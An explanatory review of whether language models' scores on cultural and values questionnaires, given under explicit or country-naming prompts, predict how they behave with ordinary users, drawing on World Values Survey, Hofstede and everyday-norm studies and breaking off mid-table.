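# Whether benchmark scores under explicit prompts predict how language models behave for ordinary users

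## What cultural and values benchmarks measure, and what it means to predict ordinary behaviour

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write for people all over the world, and researchers want to know which values and cultural assumptions appear in what they write. Most have turned questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule for comparing models.

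For example, a researcher might tell a model to answer as a citizen of Egypt and rate how important God is in its life, using only a whole number from 1 to 10. The model might answer 9. A user in Cairo might instead ask for help with a speech for her sister's wedding on Friday, without mentioning her country or religion or asking for a rating. The model might open the speech with a blessing or with a joke about the groom. People who quote benchmark scores often don't check whether the 9 helps predict what the model will write in the speech, which can only be settled by testing.

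The rating request is an explicit prompt because it states what the researcher wants to know. It is also an example of cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country or culture. The model answers in a closed format, with an option or a number. The speech request is an example of ordinary use, in which people ask in their own words for something they want, without trying to test the model. Its answer is open-ended free text.

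### The instruments

The World Values Survey is the most common source of questions. Its interviewers have asked people about religion, family, politics and morals since 1981, and they record most answers as whole numbers. The survey draws a representative sample of each country's population (*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, 2025). *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tabulates 25 earlier studies that gave surveys to language models. Nine compare the models with World Values Survey data, and 22 have the model reply with an option or a score.

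Political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used this kind of data to draw a map of the world's cultures. One axis runs from survival values to self-expression values, the other from traditional to secular-rational ones. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, rebuild the map from ten items: happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is, national pride, and two indices for post-materialism and personal autonomy. They average the answers within each of 88 countries, put the averages on a common scale, and run a principal component analysis, which finds the two weighted sums of the ten items that capture most of the variation between countries. A final rescaling gives the coordinates:

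$$x = 1.81 \cdot PC_1 + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61 \cdot PC_2 - 0.01$$

The same calculation converts a model's ten answers into a point plotted among the countries. The answer to the question about God affects where that point falls, but nobody can recover the answer from the point, and two models with the same coordinates can answer several questions differently.

Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module has 24 questions, many of them about work, and compares countries on six dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. In a typical item, respondents rate how important it is, in an ideal job, to have a boss they can respect. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the survey to ten models, telling each model that its role was an average person from a named country.

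Psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory holds that individuals differ in how they prioritise ten basic values, including benevolence, tradition, achievement, power and security. Respondents to his Portrait Values Questionnaire read short descriptions of fictional people and say how much each person is like them. The European Social Survey includes a 21-item version. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) gave this version to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Value profiles, which show the relative strength of several values within one model, are usually based on Schwartz's theory.

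Tests of cultural knowledge are different because their questions have correct answers. BLEnD, a benchmark from 2024, has over 52,000 question-answer pairs about everyday life in 16 countries, for example about the most popular indoor sport in Spain. According to *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), NormAd goes beyond recall by requiring a model to apply a norm in a situation, such as greeting someone or sitting down to dinner.

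### Four abilities under one name

Papers use the phrase "cultural alignment" for at least four different abilities. In *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), for example, it means reproducing the distribution of opinions in a population. If 70% of a country favours something, about 70% of the model's answers should too. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as responding to culturally sensitive situations in ways that match the spread of judgments in a community. For builders of knowledge tests, it mostly means getting facts right.

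BLEnD and similar benchmarks test whether a model knows a culture's norms. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) tests only whether a model can imitate the culture's members. It uses the answers of 94,728 World Values Survey respondents. The model receives a person's demographic details and a question, and has to produce that person's rating. GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to the human distribution on 75% of the questions, and Alpaca-7B, a small open model, on 11%. Both models are now several generations old.

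A model's *default position* is the answer it gives when nobody assigns it a culture or a persona. Wightman and colleagues tried to measure this by sending survey questions with no system prompt, the standing instruction that developers can place ahead of a user's text. Nguyen and Ahmad, following the protocol of an influential earlier study, told every model that it was a human being, in wordings such as "an average" or "a typical" person. This is a less clean test of the default because it still assigns a role, even though it names no country, and few people open a chat that way.

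Finally, a model can *adapt to a user*, with or without help. The woman in Cairo might write in Egyptian Arabic, mention a local shop or paste in a phone number. These are implicit cues, which suggest a background without stating it.

There is good evidence that a model can know about a culture without adapting its answers to it. For *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026), nine students wrote questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal could answer, such as the year in which the republican revolution took place. The questions were in European Portuguese and didn't name the country. A second team checked them, and 327 remained. Each model answered them twice, once with no instruction and once with a system prompt that told it to assume the context of Portuguese culture. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, got 36% right without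 the instruction and 78% with it. So for a large share of the questions, it had the knowledge but used it only when the prompt named the culture. Part of this gap comes from ambiguity, which is also common in real users' questions. The team deliberately chose questions that have a different answer in Brazil or Angola, and a short question gives a model little context.

Imitation and default behaviour may also differ inside the model. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing on language models, reports research in which the values a model expressed unprompted and those it expressed on instruction relied on partly different internal components. If this holds up, a role-play test is weak evidence about default behaviour even when both produce the same score.

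### Reliability and validity

Ye and colleagues apply terms from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to tests of language models. *Reliability* is how closely repeated or equivalent measurements agree, for example whether the God question gets the same rating on a second run or when slightly reworded. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the property it is meant to, here something like religiosity rather than a habit of choosing high numbers. *Predictive validity* is how well the score forecasts behaviour measured separately, such as the share of wedding speeches that contain a blessing. *Ecological validity* is how closely the test situation resembles the situation the claim is about.

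A test with low ecological validity may still predict behaviour. A questionnaire looks nothing like a request for a speech, but its results could in principle predict how a model responds to one. If a test doesn't resemble ordinary use, though, anyone who claims that it is predictive has to measure behaviour in both settings and show that the results correlate.

Without reliability there is nothing to show. Let reliability be the share of the variation in a score that isn't noise. A standard result in psychometrics then says that noise shrinks the correlation one can observe:

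$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{test}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{behaviour}}}$$

If the true correlation between two measures is 0.8 and half the variance in each is noise, a researcher will observe a correlation of about 0.4. A noisy benchmark predicts behaviour poorly, and a low observed correlation may come from noise in either measure even when the underlying link is strong.

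Nguyen and Ahmad measured the noise for each of 12 models on each of the ten map questions. They added the spread of answers over ten runs with different random seeds to the spread over 30 rewordings of the system prompt, then divided the sum by the spread between the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that noise exceeds the differences the benchmark is meant to detect. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 usable pairs of model and question, or 42%, which is a large share. Most of the 12 models are small open ones, but the panel also includes GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the data were collected in May and July 2026. A model's ratio depends on which other models are in the panel, so a more varied panel would lower it without any change in the model itself.

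Passing such a check is only a first step, as Nguyen and Ahmad stress. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini gave the maximum of 10 every time, which is about as reliable as answers can be. But repeating the survey question can't establish whether these models would write as warm a wedding speech for two grooms as for a bride and groom. Somebody has to request the speeches and read them to find out.

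A score can also be stable but measure the wrong thing. Sukiennik and colleagues found that their ten models gave answers clustered around the middle, whichever of 20 countries they were simulating. India's real scores on Hofstede's dimensions are near the average of the 20 countries, so India ranked as the best-aligned country by simple distance even though the models hadn't adapted to it. To correct for this, the team divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' error for that country. The United States then came first with a ratio of 1.99, and India fell to 1.02. The new metric left the top three models in place but reordered the next six, although the models' answers were the same.

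A deeper worry is construct validity, because words such as "values" may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which models' questionnaire answers do not follow the pattern that Schwartz's theory describes in people, and others in which models agree with both a statement and its reverse. A scale may therefore not measure in a model what its name suggests, although its scores could still help forecast the model's behaviour.

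### Four things a score might predict

"The benchmark predicts behaviour" can stand for four claims, and they need different evidence.

- **Level.** A model that rates the importance of God at 9 will put religious language into most of its wedding speeches.
- **Order of models.** If model A gives a higher rating than model B, A's speeches will be more religious than B's, however religious either of them is.
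- **Order of values within one model.** If a model's questionnaire answers place tradition above achievement, its speeches will dwell on family more than on careers.
- **Effect of an instruction.** If telling a model to answer as an Egyptian raises its rating, telling it that the wedding is in Egypt will change the speech in the same direction and to a similar degree.

One claim about what a benchmark predicts can hold while another fails. Suppose three models rate God at 8, 6 and 4, and 30%, 20% and 10% of their speeches contain a blessing. The ratings put the models in the right order, but anyone who took the 8 to mean "mostly religious speeches" would be badly wrong. If the 30% and the 10% were swapped, the average over the three models would stay the same but their order would be reversed. If every model put benevolence first and power last, both on the questionnaire and in its speeches,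 the order of values would carry over for each model. Yet the models' ranking on benevolence in the questionnaire could still be unrelated to their ranking in the speeches. An instruction can also add two points to every model's rating without changing the speeches.

For claims about order, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written rho. It runs from -1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. With $n$ models, and $d$ for the difference between a model's two ranks,

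$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a benchmark and 2, 1, 4, 5 and 3 on some measured behaviour. The differences in rank are -1, 1, -1, -1 and 2, and their squares add up to 8. Spearman's rho is therefore 1 - (6 × 8)/(5 × 24), or 0.6.

A rho of 0.6 is weaker than many readers would assume. In this example, the model that ranks first on the benchmark ranks second in behaviour, and the benchmark puts three of the ten possible pairs of models in the wrong order. Five models can be ordered in only 120 ways, and 21 of those give a rho of 0.6 or more, so chance alone would do this well about one time in six. The formula also works for the order of values within one model, with $n$ as the number of values, but that rho measures something different from a rho across models, and neither can replace the other.

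The scores below are a real example from the Portuguese experiment. Branco and colleagues report the percentage of their 327 questions that each model answered correctly, and the ranks are calculated from those percentages. The Gervásio models are Llama models with extra training for European Portuguese, and Sabiá had extra training for Brazilian Portuguese.

| Model | Question alone | Culture named | Rank alone | Rank named |
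|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 3 | 2 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 57.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3 | 38.5 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 40.4 | 6 | 5 |
| Sabiá 7B | 8.0 | 27.8 | 7 | 7 |

The two columns rank the models similarly (rho = 0.86), but naming the culture adds between 20 and 42 points. Somebody who read the "culture named" column as a forecast for Portuguese users who don't mention Portugal would overestimate every model in the table. A developer who wanted to know whether local training helps would also draw opposite conclusions from the two columns. With the question alone, Gervásio 70B beats Llama 70B by 14 points, so the extra Portuguese training seems to help. When the prompt names the culture, Llama leads by two points. The order of the 8B pair also reverses.

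Branco and colleagues also ran the models on 232 questions in the style of BLEnD, most of which name the country or make it obvious. Without a system prompt, the models ranked in nearly the same order as in the "question alone" results above (rho = 0.96). But telling the models to assume Portuguese culture added at most 3 points for six of them and 11 for Sabiá. It added nothing for Gemini, compared with 42 points on the other set. A benchmark of this kind would have ranked the models well without showing how much they depend on the country being named.

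These numbers support only tentative conclusions. They come from seven models and one language, and short answers were scored only on whether they contained the expected string. The models range from 7 billion parameters to a large commercial system, so differences in size probably explain much of the ranking. Rankings of closely matched models would be less stable.

### Are population surveys the right yardstick?

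Branco and colleagues think that survey-based evaluation starts from a mistake. They argue that what a group regards as its culture is mostly shared across the class and education categories that survey researchers use to sort respondents. In Portugal, for example, people love fado whatever their schooling. They add that matching a model to survey statistics implies that it can handle only one culture at best. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise a different concern in *Randomness, Not Representation*, that surveys may struggle to capture models' expressed preferences because these shift with the prompt.

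The fado example seems to show less than Branco and colleagues want. It shows that surveys of values miss shared customs, which is true, and a reason to test customs as well. It doesn't show that views on abortion or authority lie outside culture. The claim about a single culture is hard to square with studies such as Sukiennik's, in which every model played 20 nationalities in turn. (They played them poorly, but that was a finding and not an assumption of the method.)

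Wightman and colleagues collect several objections from social scientists. Some researchers find that values vary much more within countries than between them, while others argue that the nation is a powerful cultural unit. There is also evidence that World Values Survey scales don't measure the same thing everywhere, which undermines comparison outside advanced post-industrial democracies. The short Schwartz questionnaire in the European Social Survey measures values more consistently across countries. And because the World Values Survey is decades old and much discussed, its questions and published results are very likely in models' training data. Partly for that reason, Wightman and colleagues used European data from 2023 and 2024, with 50,116 respondents. Their results give some support to both views of the nation. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in agreement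 with the models as 15 social and demographic variables together, and the two combined explained substantially more than either alone.

The case for using surveys is that they supply comparable human data, which no other source does. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the World Values Survey as particularly suitable for measuring misalignment, while *Fluent but Foreign* more modestly treats such surveys as useful scaffolds for early work. Libovický considers the World Values Survey probably the most comprehensive standardized resource for the purpose. He put answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and took the average squared difference between populations, which was 0.009 for the United States and Britain and 0.069 for Germany and Iran. These figures give a scale for judging models, which a test without human respondents lacks. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was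 0.022 from the American average, about as far as one Western country is from another.

The same data also show that this measure misses correlations between answers. Someone who wants a stronger role for religion, for example, is also more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these patterns of correlation. The distance between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. For the Mistral model, in the same setup that gave the 0.022, it was 1.62. The model matched the American averages question by question, but its answers were correlated in a way unlike any of the populations he compared.

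Surveys therefore seem a defensible measure of stated attitudes, but behaviour is harder to predict, for people as well as models. Yao and colleagues asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in Schwartz's and Hofstede's questionnaires and to say which values should take priority in concrete situations, for example in family life. The questionnaire profiles only weakly recovered those priorities, which could reverse from one topic to the next. The participants themselves had picked the situations as culturally distinctive, after a filter for real conflicts between values, and this probably makes them harder to predict than everyday requests. Even so, a person's abstract ratings are a poor guide to what that person would put first in a particular case, and there is no obvious reason to expect a model's ratings to be a better one.

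## Survey scores when the model is told to answer as a citizen of a named country

Researchers who want a model to represent a culture often just tell it to. One team tried this with GPT-3 and five countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) later tested the approach with 107 countries and territories, and several studies have since followed its pattern. The 2024 version in *PNAS Nexus* covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o.

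### The original experiment

Each model answered the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map once as a human being with no country specified and once as a native of each country. The prompts differed only in how they described the respondent.

| Part of the prompt | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | "You are an average human being…" | "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand…" |
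| Task | "…responding to the following survey question" | the same |
| Question | for example, how happy you are, from 1 (very) to 4 (not at all) | the same |
| Format | a number only, without reasons | the same |

The team reworked the formatting instructions until the models reliably gave only the answer. They also repeated the test with nine other descriptions, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", on every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could do so.

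To place a model on the map, they first put its answers on the same footing as people's. Take the model's answer $a_i$ to question $i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Then add up the ten results, using the weights $w_{ik}$ that the human data give each question on axis $k$:

$$z_i = \frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad PC_k = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_{ik}\, z_i$$

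The rescaling given earlier turns the two sums into coordinates, and the average over the ten descriptions is the model's position. The score for a country is the straight-line distance between the model and that country's human respondents:

$$d = \sqrt{(x_{\text{model}} - x_{\text{country}})^2 + (y_{\text{model}} - y_{\text{country}})^2}$$

The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers. The weights come from how those answers correlate with each other, and Libovický found a model to be least like any human population in these correlations.

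With no country named, all five models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country cut the average distance between the model's answers and that country's from 2.42 to 1.57 for GPT-4o, from 2.69 to 1.65 for GPT-4, and from 2.71 to 1.77 for GPT-4-turbo. The distance fell less for the two older models. A distance of 1.57 is still large, about the same as that between Uruguay's answers and GPT-4o's when no country is named.

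Part of this gain is nearly automatic. Without a named country, each model has a single position, which cannot be near both Finland and Jordan. Naming the country lets the model take a different position for each of the 107 countries, so even crude knowledge of the world should reduce the average distance.

Depending on the model, the instruction brought answers closer to the country's own for 71% to 81% of countries. For the other 19% to 29%, it made no difference or made the answers worse. The table gives GPT-4o's distances for Jordan, where the instruction worked very well, and for the five places where it increased the distance most.

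| Country or territory | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

GPT-4o gave answers very close to the Finnish average until somebody told it to be Finnish.

### Letting software write the instruction

Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with five models whose weights anyone can download. Telling the model it was a citizen of the country again helped on average. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 2.22 to 0.97, and the other four fell from a range of 2.79–3.15 to a range of 1.69–2.01.

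The team then tested whether a computer could find a better instruction than one written by a person. They used DSPy, a software framework that tunes the wording of prompts. One language model proposes instructions, and the model under test answers the ten questions with each instruction for each country in a training set. DSPy calculates the answers' average distance from the human data, keeps the wording with the smallest distance and uses it to guide further proposals. The researchers held back a different fifth of the countries for testing each time, so that every country was in the test set once.

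The best of four set-ups, which used a 120-billion-parameter model to write the instructions, beat the handwritten sentence for four of the five models. Llama 4 improved most, from 2.01 to 0.82. The handwritten sentence remained the best for Llama 3.3, and it also beat some set-ups for other models. When a 1-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions, the same method clearly beat the handwritten sentence only for Llama 4.

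Testing on new countries is a useful safeguard, because an instruction tuned on Jordan and Peru might have failed for Kenya. But training and testing used the same ten questions, so the result shows that a tuned instruction carries over to new countries, but not whether it would carry over to new questions. Eren and colleagues warn that a shorter distance on the map need not mean appropriate behaviour in open-ended writing, long conversations or document analysis.

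Tuning also makes the score harder to use as a forecast. Suppose untuned models with shorter distances also wrote more suitable wedding speeches. Once a developer searches for wording that shortens the distance, it can shrink for reasons unrelated to speeches, and the relationship may no longer hold.

### More questions and other questionnaires

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) is a broader test than a map built from ten questions. It used 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's module, in 11 languages, each paired with one country. The experiments ran between November 2024 and April 2025, according to the 2025 preprint. The ten models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all of which newer models have since replaced.

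The design separates the effect of the language from the effect of naming a country. In one condition, the model answered in a language such as Turkish "from the perspective of a human". In another, it answered in English from the perspective of a Turkish person, and in a third, it answered in Turkish from the perspective of a Turkish person. For each of Hofstede's dimensions, the researchers checked whether the countries whose people score high also score high in the model's answers.

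Models' scores correlated more strongly with human scores when the prompt named the country than when only the prompt's language changed. On individualism, the average correlation across models was 0.36 when only the language changed and 0.78 when an English prompt named the country. On indulgence, it rose from 0.02 to 0.66. Correlations also rose on long-term orientation (0.14 to 0.38) and masculinity (-0.07 to 0.37), but remained much weaker. All of these figures are based on about 11 countries. Naming the country in the local language was no more effective than naming it in English.

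Even so, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté conclude that the instruction doesn't remove a systematic bias towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. All the models, whichever country produced them, gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive answers on some, such as social tolerance.

The bias is easiest to see on contested moral questions. *LLMs and Cultural Values* measures variation between countries as the standard deviation of their average answers divided by the mean. Across all the World Values Survey questions, the models varied almost as much as people when an English prompt named the country (0.18 against 0.21). But the models varied much less than people on whether homosexuality is justifiable (0.29 against 0.59) and on abortion (0.18 against 0.45). On some of the qualities that parents might encourage in children, they varied about twice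 as much as people. So the overall figure looks right partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Some of the variation was caricature. When told to answer as a Dutch person and imagine an ideal job, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. When told to answer as a Russian, Llama began several answers with "Comrade". A questionnaire score leaves out this text because it records only the number that follows.

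Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used only Hofstede's questionnaire, with eight models and six countries: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Each model answered it 50 times for each country and 50 more times as "an average person" with no country named. The score is the sum of the absolute gaps between model and country on Hofstede's six dimensions, so a lower score means a closer match.

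The study's table of models calculates percentage changes from the total after prompting, while its table of countries uses the total before prompting. Using the total after prompting overstates DeepSeek-V3.1's improvement, listed as 30.9%, and understates how much Llama 3.1 got worse, listed as 27.3%. All percentage changes below use the total before prompting.

| Model | Total, no country named | Total, country named | Change |
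|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1,234.15 | 931.33 | -24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,037.01 | 792.42 | -23.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1,173.81 | 1,005.85 | -14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,214.70 | 1,049.50 | -13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,010.67 | 896.37 | -11.3% |
| GPT-4 | 710.48 | 668.39 | -5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,014.61 | 978.25 | -3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 699.03 | 961.95 | +37.6% |

Seven of the eight models came slightly closer to the human scores. Across all models and countries, the average gap on a dimension fell from 28 points to 25, on a scale where human populations mostly score between 0 and 100. The gap shrank by between 13% and 22% for India, Japan, China and the United States, but grew by 3.5% for Iran and 13.6% for France. When told to be French, all eight models gave answers closer to the American scores than to the French ones.

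The distances are also unreliable because Hofstede's formulas add a constant to each dimension, and the human data don't include the constants used to produce them. *LLMs and Cultural Values* therefore treats absolute scores as impossible to compare and relies on correlations, which a constant can't affect. Luther and Brown chose constants that put the midpoint of their own models' range at 50, so one more model with extreme answers would have shifted every other model's score and every distance in the table. The before-and-after changes are probably less fragile than the claims about which country a model is "closest" to, since both halves of the comparison use the same constants, but the choice of constants can still affect them.

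### Societies that look too similar

Values questionnaires cover topics such as God, abortion and ideal bosses, but an assistant more often needs to know whether it is acceptable to laugh at a funeral or flirt at work. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested knowledge of such norms in GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much newer than most models in this literature. Their human data come from 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations from -2.5 to +2.5. The models had to estimate the average rating in a named society instead of answering as a citizen, so the study tests knowledge rather than imitation.

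A model can misjudge how much societies differ and, separately, which societies are stricter. Across societies, the four models' estimates had only 0.43 to 0.49 times the spread of the real ratings. To test whether the models identified the stricter societies, the researchers correlated estimates with ratings across societies, one scenario at a time. The average correlations were between 0.23 and 0.33, and correcting for noise raised them only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

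Together the errors are worse than either looks alone. The slope of the line that predicts a model's estimate from the real rating is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spreads:

$$\text{slope} = r \times \frac{SD_{\text{model}}}{SD_{\text{survey}}}$$

If people in one society rate a behaviour a full point more acceptable than people in another, GPT-5's estimates for the two societies differ by about 0.13 points on average (0.27 × 0.49). The same calculation gives between 0.10 and 0.16 for the other three models. These figures are approximate because the calculation multiplies averages over scenarios.

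Within a single society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than the survey respondents did, so they weren't simply favouring middling numbers. Their ratings distinguished acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, but captured differences between societies much less well. They did best on kissing and flirting and badly on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar, but they treat the explanation as provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

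The human samples are weak because about 70% of respondents were students and none of the samples was nationally representative. Asking GPT-5 about students specifically and comparing its estimates with the students' own ratings raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30, so the mismatch in population explains little of the low correlation. Prompting in local languages improved the estimates somewhat more, but every model still understated the differences between countries. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful comparison because both used the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models recovered the difference between them, in English or in Arabic.

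These results suggest that the good scores on the values map are less general than they looked. An instruction can bring a model's answers close to a country's average on ten well-known survey questions even when the model is often wrong about what people there find rude. The results also fit Sukiennik's finding that simulated nationalities cluster around the middle.

### Why a steered score leaves the default unmeasured

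A better score when the prompt names a country shows that the model can be steered on those questions, meaning that an instruction can change its answers. It can't show how the model answers without that instruction, because the instruction helped produce the score.

GPT-4o's steered scores alone would suggest that it suits Jordanians (0.36) far better than Finns (2.43). Without the instruction, the order is reversed, with Finland at 0.20 and Jordan at 4.10. Most Jordanians who use GPT-4o haven't told it to answer as an average human being born in Jordan, so the 4.10 is more relevant to them, although it is still a survey score.

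Models' rankings with no country named don't reliably predict their rankings with one either. The rank correlation between average distances with and without a named country is 0.4 for the five models of Tao and colleagues, 0.43 for Luther and Brown's eight, and 0.7 for the five open models. With so few models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from chance. Among Luther and Brown's models, Llama 3.1 had the lowest total with no country named but the fifth lowest with one.

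At best, these studies measure something close to the default when they name no country, since a model may take the role of "an average human being" as a request to guess what most people think. The result also seems to depend on the questionnaire. With no country named, GPT-4 was closest to English-speaking countries on the values map, but on Hofstede's dimensions it was closest to Iran and furthest from the United States among the six countries (subject to the problem with the constants).

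*LLMs and Cultural Values* also tested prompts that gave no perspective, and the models then switched between answering as people and answering as AI systems. Asked how important leisure time is in its life, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an AI has no need of leisure. It gave a usable answer only 55% of the time, compared with 96% when an English prompt named a country. The researchers excluded this condition from nearly all their analyses, which was reasonable for their purposes, but it was the condition most like an ordinary conversation.

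Everyday norms are easier to ask about without assigning a role, since a model can rate how acceptable it is to laugh at a funeral without playing a person. When Eriksson and colleagues left the society out of the prompt, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States was second closest. The ratings weren't especially close to Americans' actual survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies.

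Tao and colleagues write that people's answers to values surveys correlate with some of their real behaviour, but that nobody can assume a model's answers predict what it does in everyday conversations. They also call for tests of cultural prompting on longer texts and more complicated tasks.

### Putting the country in the system prompt

The best defence of these scores is that developers can put the instruction in the system prompt, so it applies without users typing it. Tao and colleagues recommend cultural prompting because it is cheap, flexible and works in any language, and Luther and Brown favour it because it scales. If a bank in Amman serves only Jordanian customers and always includes the instruction in its chatbot's system prompt, then its customers ordinarily use the model with that instruction, and a test that names the country is the right one.

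A general assistant has a harder task because it must first work out the user's country. An internet address or billing record gives a location, which is wrong for travellers and often misleading for migrants. Language is a poor substitute because Arabic, English, Spanish and Portuguese are each spoken in many countries with different values. The developer could ask users, but some would decline, and others would give a nationality that has little to do with how they live.

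Even when the prompt names the user's actual country, it gives the model only a national average to match, and Wightman and colleagues found that social background mattered about as much as country. For example, a secular student in Amman and her devout grandfather would get the same prompt, which might move the model's answers closer to his views and further from hers.

The developer would also have to know what each request is for. A Jordanian who wants help with a condolence letter to a Finnish colleague needs Finnish norms, or perhaps a mix of Finnish and Jordanian ones. The developer should also leave the instruction out for countries where it does harm, which would require a list of those countries for each model and new tests with each release. Based on GPT-4o's scores, that list would include Finland and Switzerland.

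The experiments tell the model to answer as a citizen of a country such as Thailand. A developer would more likely tell the model that the user lives in Thailand and leave it to work out when that matters, because someone who wants help with a tax form doesn't need the assistant to answer as a Thai citizen. The map and Hofstede studies measure how well a model imitates a Thai survey respondent, which is a different skill from recognising when a Thai user needs a different answer.

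## Survey scores when the wording and answer format change

Anyone who gives a questionnaire to a model has to make choices that have nothing to do with culture, such as whether "very important" comes first or last, whether the scale has a midpoint, and whether the model may explain itself before it answers. Ordinary users don't make these choices. A woman who wants a wedding speech, for example, doesn't give the model a list of options. If a model's score depends on these choices, it is unclear which version of the score should be used to predict the speech it writes for her.

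*Randomness, Not Representation* covers the widest range of such choices. The team tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. These were leading models in early 2025, and all now have successors. In the main experiments, the team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero and averaged the results of three runs.

### Reversing the answer options

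The first test used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of World Values Survey and Pew Research Center questions. Each question had a four-point scale and human data from 15 countries. In one comparison, the researchers reversed the options, so that "very important" moved from 1 to 4. In another, they asked the model to reply with an option's text instead of its number.

Suppose a model tends to pick option 1 when it has no other basis for choosing. Asked how important religion is, it will answer "very important" if that is option 1, and "not at all important" if the order is reversed. Reversing the options therefore moves its score from one end of a 0-to-1 scale to the other, even though the question is the same.

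To judge whether such shifts matter, the team compared them with the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on the same 0-to-1 scale. All five models changed their answers significantly when only the format changed, and the shifts were often larger than 0.114. The format alone could therefore produce an error as large as the typical difference between countries, and the error would need to be well below that for a researcher to tell whether a model answers more like Nigerians or more like Germans.

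The true shifts may be larger still. The study defines the size of an effect as

$$|w_1\mu_1 - w_2\mu_2|$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average answers in the two formats and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares of answers that come from each. With equally many answers in both formats, each weight is 0.5 and the formula gives half the gap between the averages. If the team applied it as printed, a shift of 0.114 means that the averages differ by 0.228.

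The researchers chose these format changes partly because they also affect people, but they didn't measure how far the same reversal would move human averages on these 180 questions. So the study can't show that models are less stable than people. This hardly matters for forecasting a model's behaviour, because a score that depends on the layout is a poor guide whether or not people's answers also depend on it.

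### Rating cover letters

The second set of tests is closer to something people really use models for. From a dataset of cover letters for technology jobs, the team drew 100 letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. GPT-4o rewrote each letter twice, for example once in an individualist tone and once in a collectivist one. The models then rated the 600 pairs, while the researchers varied how they asked:

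- The model either compared two letters or rated each separately.
- The scale had four, five or six points.
- The model played a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant.
- The model either gave only a rating or first wrote two or three sentences of reasoning.

The table shows the size of each effect. An asterisk marks results that had a probability below 1% of occurring by chance. The study measures the effects of scale and role differently from the other two effects, so it is safer to compare numbers within a column than across a row.

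| Dimension | Comparing or rating separately | Points on the scale | Role | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
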